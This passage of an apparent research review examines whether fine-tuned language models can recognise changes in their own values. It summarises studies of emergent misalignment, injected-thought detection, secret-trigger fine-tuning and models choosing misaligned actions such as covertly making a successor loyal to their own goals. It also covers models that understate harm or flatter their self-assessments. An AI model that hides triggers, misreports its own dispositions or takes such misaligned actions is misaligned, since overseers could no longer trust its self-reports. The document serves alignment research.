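Whether a harmful model describes itself as harmful also depends on what it was trained on. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad advice or code and asked each model whether it was more like a well-behaved AI system or a harmful one. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice chose the harmful system in 96% to 100% of trials, while those trained on insecure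 code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the well-behaved system every time. Yet when given ten attempts at each question, the model trained on bad security advice gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions, and the model trained on bad legal advice did so for 92%.

Even those three models rated themselves somewhat worse than the original model rated itself, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04. A researcher using only the rating scales would have concluded that they partly recognized the change, but one using only the two descriptions would have concluded that they didn't.

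Weckauff and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the models that described themselves accurately. Fine-tuning may have taught these models to play a malicious character, which would describe itself as malicious. The description would then match the behavior even if the model had not examined itself.

### Behavior first, self-description later

A model's description of itself can also be out of date for a while. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines based on hidden weights for noise, price and three other features. The researchers set the weights at random, so the models could not guess them from common sense, and the training showed only which machine he chose.

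They then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much each feature mattered to him. They had not trained it to describe the preferences. In a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, the preferences implied by its choices soon correlated at 0.82 with the hidden ones, but its stated preferences correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

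Atkinson and colleagues traced the difference to where the model stored what it had learned. By late in training, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the network, perhaps early enough for the parts that put things into words to use them. In a smaller model that normally couldn't report its preferences, training only the early layers made its reports much more accurate.

If a company stopped training at the earlier point, the model's choices would have changed but its descriptions of them would not yet match. This delay may not be general, since it didn't appear in the Gemma models also tested, and most of the smaller Qwen models never learned to report the preferences at all. The preferences also belonged to fictional characters, and a model that can report what Gregor Samsa wants in a washing machine may be less accurate about its own willingness to lie.

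### Noticing a planted thought

So far, the evidence compares what models say with what they do. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey also inserted representations into a model's processing, as in his forced-word test, and asked whether it noticed. To get a representation of a word such as "dust", he recorded the network's internal activity when he asked about that word and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the representation while it answered.

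A trial counted as a success only if Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected a thought before mentioning the injected word, and identified the thought correctly. It succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength, and never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it agreeable. When it failed, it sometimes denied noticing anything but used the injected word in its answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it said it detected no injected thought and that the ocean was calm.

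Newer studies of other models also found that the models can notice something, but they dispute what the models notice. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models often detected an injection but couldn't identify it, and made up a common, concrete word such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the researchers injected nothing but told the model in writing that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had seemed to detect injections often reported one here too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still couldn't tell the two cases apart. They may have sensed only that something was unusual.

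A model's answers can also understate what it has detected. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model almost always denied that a concept had been injected earlier in the conversation, although its internal activity showed signs that it had detected one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It also became better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, so a greater tendency to say yes can't explain the improvement. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) reports that detection is strongest when a model answers as the assistant it was trained to be, which suggests that the ability comes largely from training after the initial stage. *Training Introspective Behavior*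 (2025) describes a model with only seven billion weights that learned to name injected concepts it had not encountered in training.

These experiments are the best evidence that a model's reports can depend on its internal state and not only on the text it has read, but they are weaker evidence about value drift. An injected thought disturbs a model whose weights are unchanged, so the disturbance stands out against the model's normal processing. Fine-tuning changes that normal processing, so even a model that is good at detecting unusual internal states might not recognize a disposition as unusual if its new weights produce it every time.

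### Asking a model what has changed

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) examines a closely related problem. Agarwal fine-tuned a small Llama model on recipes in which he had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar, without telling the model why. When asked which ingredients it would choose for a dish, the model left out all five 90% of the time, up from 4% before training. Its recipes left out all five 94% of the time, so it had accurately described what it would use.

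Agarwal then asked the model to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. On average, it named only 0.16 of the five ingredients. The question required it to compare its own cooking with ordinary cooking, and training had distorted its idea of ordinary cooking too. When asked what a professional chef would use, it included at least one of the five ingredients in 93% of its answers before training, but only 36% afterwards. When he trained a model with rewards for avoiding the ingredients, instead of with example recipes, the figure after training was 14%. A model asked how its values have changed would have a similar difficulty if training had altered both its values and its picture of its earlier self.

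The weights may still contain the information. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, whenever a message began with a secret code. When they asked the copies what topic they had been trained on, the answers scored about 1.2 on a five-point scale. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on copies whose topics they knew. With the adapter attached, 100 copies not used in its training scored 4.76.

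The low score partly reflects the design, because the copies behaved normally unless they saw the code, and they scored higher when the question included it. An adapter trained either to identify hidden topics or to summarize news stories that a model had learned was also nearly useless at the other task. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses a similar method to make models state a wider range of behaviors they have learned.

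An adapter of this kind doesn't give a model a memory of its earlier state. The researchers started every copy from the same original and trained the adapter on a record of what they had changed in each one. The adapter still depends on that outside record, which is now built into its weights. If a company fine-tuned such a model twice, the adapter might describe all its differences from the original without identifying which were recent.

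None of these studies directly asked a fine-tuned model whether its values had changed. Researchers could test whether a model recognizes such a change by asking it how its earlier version would have answered a set of questions about values, then comparing its replies with the earlier version's saved answers. They should also ask an unmodified copy, because a model that always said it had changed would be right every time if they tested only fine-tuned models.

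## Whether learning from human self-description would pass on the blind spot

Language models learn much of how to talk about themselves from human writing, so they may also learn human mistakes about change. The argument runs as follows:

1. When people describe themselves, they understate how much they change.
2. Models learn to describe themselves from such descriptions.
3. Later training does not correct what they learned.
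4. Models will therefore understate their own value drift.

The conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, because a model might understate its drift for reasons unrelated to human autobiography.

### What human writing says about change

The evidence that people understate change is strongest for particular opinions, as in the busing and spanking experiments. In the 2013 studies, people reported a good deal of past change but forecast little. A model that copied this whole pattern would therefore report that it had changed a lot, understate changes in particular opinions, and predict little further change.

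Those findings come from people answering psychologists' questions, but models learn from a different mix of text. People are presumably more likely to write about a year that changed their life than about an uneventful one. Conversion stories such as Augustine's *Confessions* dwell on change and may exaggerate it. Diaries record what someone thought at the time, so a model trained on a person's diary and memoir could learn how the two differ. Overall, this mix of text might overstate change.

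Models also learn from research on the end-of-history illusion, and many can probably explain it, but being able to explain it may not help them avoid it. When Sprengholz and colleagues told participants how common memory errors are, the participants' recall did not significantly improve.

### Where models get their self-descriptions

Human self-description is one of several sources for a chatbot's picture of itself. *The Artificial Self*, a paper about identity in AI systems, lists developers' instructions, human defaults, fiction about AI and the output of earlier models. Some later models have wrongly claimed to be ChatGPT. Others have mentioned physical actions or personal experiences that they could not have had, as if a person were answering.

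Text about AI can strongly affect what a model does when it answers as an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one version's documents the systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. One of the two actions was always misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals.

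| Training text | Misaligned choices in scenarios the invented documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model's answers about what it would do thus depend partly on its training text. But these documents described AI systems, and the filter did not target human memoirs and diaries. The experiment shows that models can adopt a role from text about it, but not that they apply people's self-descriptions to themselves.

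### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that models pick up human habits of self-consistency. People tend to move toward a position they believe they freely chose to defend, as in Bem and McConnell's experiment. Many psychologists attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of contradicting oneself. To look for the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin on four seven-point scales.

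In the first study, which used 50 essays of each kind, GPT-4o rated Putin 2.2 standard deviations higher after a positive essay than after the unrelated one, and 1.8 lower after a negative essay. The second study used 900 essays. In half the conversations, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. In the other half, they demanded one kind. The table shows how far the ratings moved compared with the unrelated essay, with Cohen's *d* in brackets.

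| Essay | Shift when told what to write | Shift when offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 (2.01) | +1.24 (2.75) |
| Against Putin | −0.81 (1.37) | −1.09 (1.83) |

About three quarters of the shift appeared even when GPT-4o was given no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift may be a context window effect, in which a positive essay in the context makes later text more likely to be positive. But they argue that this effect would not depend on choice, and when they had another model rate the essays, differences in quality did not explain why choice mattered. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human self, but say it is most likely a kind of mimicry and not a sign of consciousness.

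In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey repeated the first study three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying it in others. The ratings moved toward the essay's position either way, so the basic shift doesn't require the model to be keeping its ratings consistent with its own behavior. They add that small changes in wording can alter a model's output for no humanlike reason. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr's team rejected the charge that they had treated the model as human and presented new data that they said invalidated the critics' evidence.

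The three reruns did not vary free choice, so they don't explain the extra shift. But the evidence that choice has an effect is limited, because the two instructions differed in more than choice. One was polite and explained why the researchers needed the essay, and the other was an order. Comparing many polite and blunt wordings, with and without a choice, would show which difference mattered.

People may not show the choice effect reliably either. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* reports tests of 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Writing an essay against their own view shifted people's attitudes more than writing a neutral one, but having more choice made no significant difference. Other psychologists have suggested that laboratory settings or changing times might explain the failure to find a choice effect. If the result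 holds, GPT-4o's behavior matched textbook descriptions of people better than it matched the people tested. It may have learned the pattern from decades of writing about it. If so, it inherited the pattern from what people say about human nature, as premise 2 requires, but people need not actually have that pattern.

Not every model shows such shifts. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 2 to play participants in three classic dissonance experiments. In one, a character spends half an hour turning pegs and then gets $5 to tell the next participant that it was fun. Characters without special instructions never changed their attitudes. The only ones that did worked through explicit steps based on a psychological theory, after the researchers had adjusted the simulations by hand. Gemma was playing human characters,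 so this did not repeat the Putin study, but it is evidence against the idea that every model trained on human text will show the pattern unprompted.

Lehr and colleagues also didn't ask GPT-4o how it would have rated Putin before the essay. Bem and McConnell asked their participants to recall their earlier attitudes, which is how they found that people had not noticed the change. The Putin study therefore bears on whether models adjust their opinions to fit their actions, but not on whether they fail to notice the change.

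### Whether later training corrects the habit

Tice's team gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference optimization. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one that had learned from stories of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model that had learned from stories of badly behaved AI ended up choosing misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Later training can therefore preserve an early habit or reverse it.

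Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come from its initial training or from fine-tuning. They took two models after their initial training and fine-tuned each on both its own original instructions and the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and measured 32 human-style biases, such as framing and anchoring. Models with the same initial training had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions. On a measure of how well models form groups, from −1 to 1, grouping them by initial training scored 0.104 and grouping them by instructions scored 0.028.

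Even 0.104 indicates loose groups, and the two original models differed in architecture as well as in text. The researchers found the same pattern in another pair of models, so chance is a less likely explanation. But a model can show a framing effect without describing itself, so the result only makes it more plausible that a bias about one's own change would survive fine-tuning.

Neither team tried to teach its models how they had changed. Ordinary training may not teach this either, since nothing in it rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies, as Blandfort and Pawar point out. Developers can add such a reward. *Introspection Adapters* describes pairing the correct account of what a model has learned with accounts of unrelated behaviors, which shows the model which answer to prefer. Goel and colleagues also trained models to describe their own modifications. Premise 3 is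 therefore a claim about what developers usually do, and it could stop being true.

Heavy fine-tuning may cause a separate problem, regardless of what a model learned from memoirs. The models in *Looking Inward* kept their self-predictions up to date after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of new behavior, but with more examples they lost the ability to predict their own behavior. A model's self-predictions might therefore be least accurate after its largest changes.

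### A system with no record of its past

A model could also understate its drift because it has lost the information it would need. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes a fine-tuned model's weights as

*θ*₀ + *τ*,

where *θ*₀ stands for the original weights and *τ* for the change. After fine-tuning, the model runs on the sum alone. Asking it how far it has moved is like telling someone that two numbers add up to 60 and asking for the second number.

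Suppose a model now admits uncertainty 60% of the time and can't remember its earlier rate. If that rate was equally likely to have been 90% or 30%, the model's best single guess is 60%. That guess implies no change, but the rate changed by 30 points in either case. This is Ellenberg's objection to the 2013 forecasts, applied to the past. Even a perfectly rational system would make this error, without vanity or any training on human text. Ross's theory of memory describes people in a similar position, though they usually remember something of their past.

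This explanation predicts that the model will lack information about how far it has moved, but not that it will always report too little change. If asked directly for the amount of change, a model could correctly answer "about 30 points" based on how much fine-tuning usually alters behavior, even without information about the direction.

Models have a similar difficulty writing from a standpoint other than their own. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting present-day models to write as people of an earlier period produces convincing results. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 avoided the problem because it had no later knowledge to suppress. The parallel is loose, since present-day models never had the outlook of 1914.

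The present weights contain some traces of the past. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models that had been through one round of fine-tuning and then a second that returned their behavior to its original level. The models still differed in the probability they assigned to text from the first round, in ways that reflected their training history. A researcher who knows which text to test can find these traces. A model asked about its values would have to find them unaided and put them into words, and no experiment has yet shown a model doing that. The structural explanation is therefore strong for a model that can rely only on its ordinary answers, but weaker for one with an adapter or access to its old outputs.

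### Answers that any assistant would give

The other rival explanation is that a model gives the answer about change that a typical assistant would give. This needs no special theory of memory and accounts for most of what Blandfort and Pawar found, including that models' predictions about themselves fit other models almost as well. It also explains why some models have claimed to be ChatGPT. On this view, a model asked about its past produces a familiar kind of sentence rather than trying to reconstruct that past. The sentence might be that its developers update it regularly, or that its core values have stayed the same.

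A model that describes its own change by repeating what typical assistants write can be wrong in either direction. If they describe a moderate amount of change, a model that has barely changed will overstate its drift, and one that has changed a great deal will understate it. An unmodified copy would give the same answer as these two models.

The main evidence against this explanation is that some models correctly describe traits that ordinary assistants don't have, such as the models Betley and colleagues trained to take risks. The models that Vaugrante and colleagues made harmful also rated themselves worse after that training and better after retraining. But the trivia models' self-ratings improved more than their behavior did. The full-size GPT-4.1 nearly recovered, with its harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller versions remained much more harmful than their self-ratings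 implied.

The two scales are not equivalent, and nobody asked these models whether they had changed. Still, a model that had inherited a human tendency to minimize change should have reported too little improvement, not too much. The models would overstate their improvement in this way if they went back to giving an ordinary assistant's answers after being retrained on correct ones. A bias toward flattering self-descriptions would have the same effect, because the change was for the better.

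### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Marta remembers being 34 and regards the woman who filled in the old form as herself. A model has no such felt continuity across an update. *The Artificial Self* notes that developers can pause a model, copy it or return it to an earlier state, and that "you" could refer to its weights, its character, one conversation or a series of releases. A company might replace the weights while keeping the character the same. If someone then asked the model "Have you changed?", either yes or no could be true, depending on whether "you" meant the weights or the character.

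Quoidbach and colleagues suggested that people resist the idea of change because they like who they are. We can't assume that models have this motive, although some of their answers look as if they did. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* that Banaji and two co-authors found what they call "self-love" in GPT, Gemini and Claude on a word-association task. Blandfort and Pawar's models likewise predicted less harmful behavior when the question was about themselves. But models without any self-regard could have learned to speak well of themselves from human text or from training to be a reassuring assistant.

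A model's past is also much easier to check than Marta's. Nobody can ask the 34-year-old Marta new questions, but a developer who keeps the old weights can question the earlier model at any time and place its answers in the new model's context. How much the model is given to read matters. When Wu left out the models' earlier reasons, some models accepted false choices far more often. The model also can't consult records that nobody supplies, and it may not notice if someone has altered the ones it receives.

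### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could train two versions of a model from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text without human self-narratives, such as memoirs, diaries and posts about how the writer has changed. They could repeat documents to keep the amount of training equal, as Tice's team did after their filter flagged 9.3% of the main training text. Self-narratives would be harder to filter out than discussion of AI, because people talk about their past even in recipes and product reviews.

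Both versions would get the same later training, which would include nothing about how models change. The researchers would then fine-tune copies of each so that one tendency, such as declining resources a task doesn't require, shifted by 0, 10 or 30 percentage points. They would test each copy before and after to confirm the size of the shift. Half of the changes should be improvements and half should be for the worse, so that a bias toward flattering self-descriptions isn't mistaken for a bias about change.

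Before fine-tuning, the researchers would show each model some of the coming training examples and ask it to predict how far the tendency would move. Afterwards, they would ask it to estimate how far the tendency had moved. Asking for an amount without a direction avoids Ellenberg's objection. *The Artificial Self* reports that a model's description of its own nature can shift with the questioner's assumptions, so the researchers should also vary the wording of the questions.

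All the numbers in this table are invented, and they are in percentage points.

| Explanation | Human self-narratives | Forecast before a 30-point change | Recalled after no change | Recalled after a 10-point change | Recalled after a 30-point change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Included | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Inheritance | Removed | 20 | 1 | 8 | 22 |
| Structural | Included | 20 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
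| Structural | Removed | 20 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Typical assistant | Included | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Typical assistant | Removed | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If models inherit the blind spot from human self-narratives, a model trained on them will show the human pattern, recalling more change than it forecasts and understating both. Removing the narratives should make its answers more accurate. The structural explanation predicts that the model will instead forecast more change than it recalls. Before fine-tuning, it still has its old tendencies and can read the training examples, so it can make a reasonable forecast. Afterwards, it no longer has the old tendencies to compare with the new ones. If models' answers instead reflect what a typical assistant would say, they will hardly depend on how much the model has changed.

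The formula for human recollection summarizes these patterns. If the measured change is *m*, the recalled change is

*wm* + (1 − *w*)*d*,

where *w* is the weight of real information about the past and *d* is the change the model assumes. In the top row, recalled change rises by 9 points as measured change rises by 30, so *w* is 9/30, or 0.3. Without self-narratives, *w* is 21/30, or 0.7. It is 0.1 in both structural rows and 0 in both rows for the typical assistant, where *d* is 12.

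Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose that after a 30-point change, models trained on self-narratives recall 10 points of it and models trained without them recall 13. Removing the narratives then recovers only 3 of the 20 missing points, so most of the error must have another cause.

The researchers could narrow that cause by putting the earlier model's answers in the context. If missing information was the problem, both versions should come close to the measured change. A model with an inherited habit of minimizing change might still dismiss the differences. The researchers could also train a version without text about AI assistants, which should alter the answers only if models are repeating what assistants typically say. They could train another version on narratives that exaggerate change. If it overstated its own drift, that would be the most direct evidence that models inherit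 such habits from human text.

Each model in Tice's study took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a chip used in data centers. Training three copies of each of the two main versions, to rule out differences due to chance, would take about 120,000 hours. Testing the effect of adding text takes less computing than testing the effect of removing it. Tice's team got most of the benefit of their stories about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last tenth of the initial training, so researchers could start by testing the exaggerated narratives.

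A model of that size might be unable to report its own tendencies. Both versions would then do equally badly, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that self-narratives don't matter. To check, they could train an adapter on copies whose changes they know and test it on the rest. If the adapter can describe the changes in the remaining copies, the weights contain information that the models failed to report. If it can't, the experiment needs a larger model.
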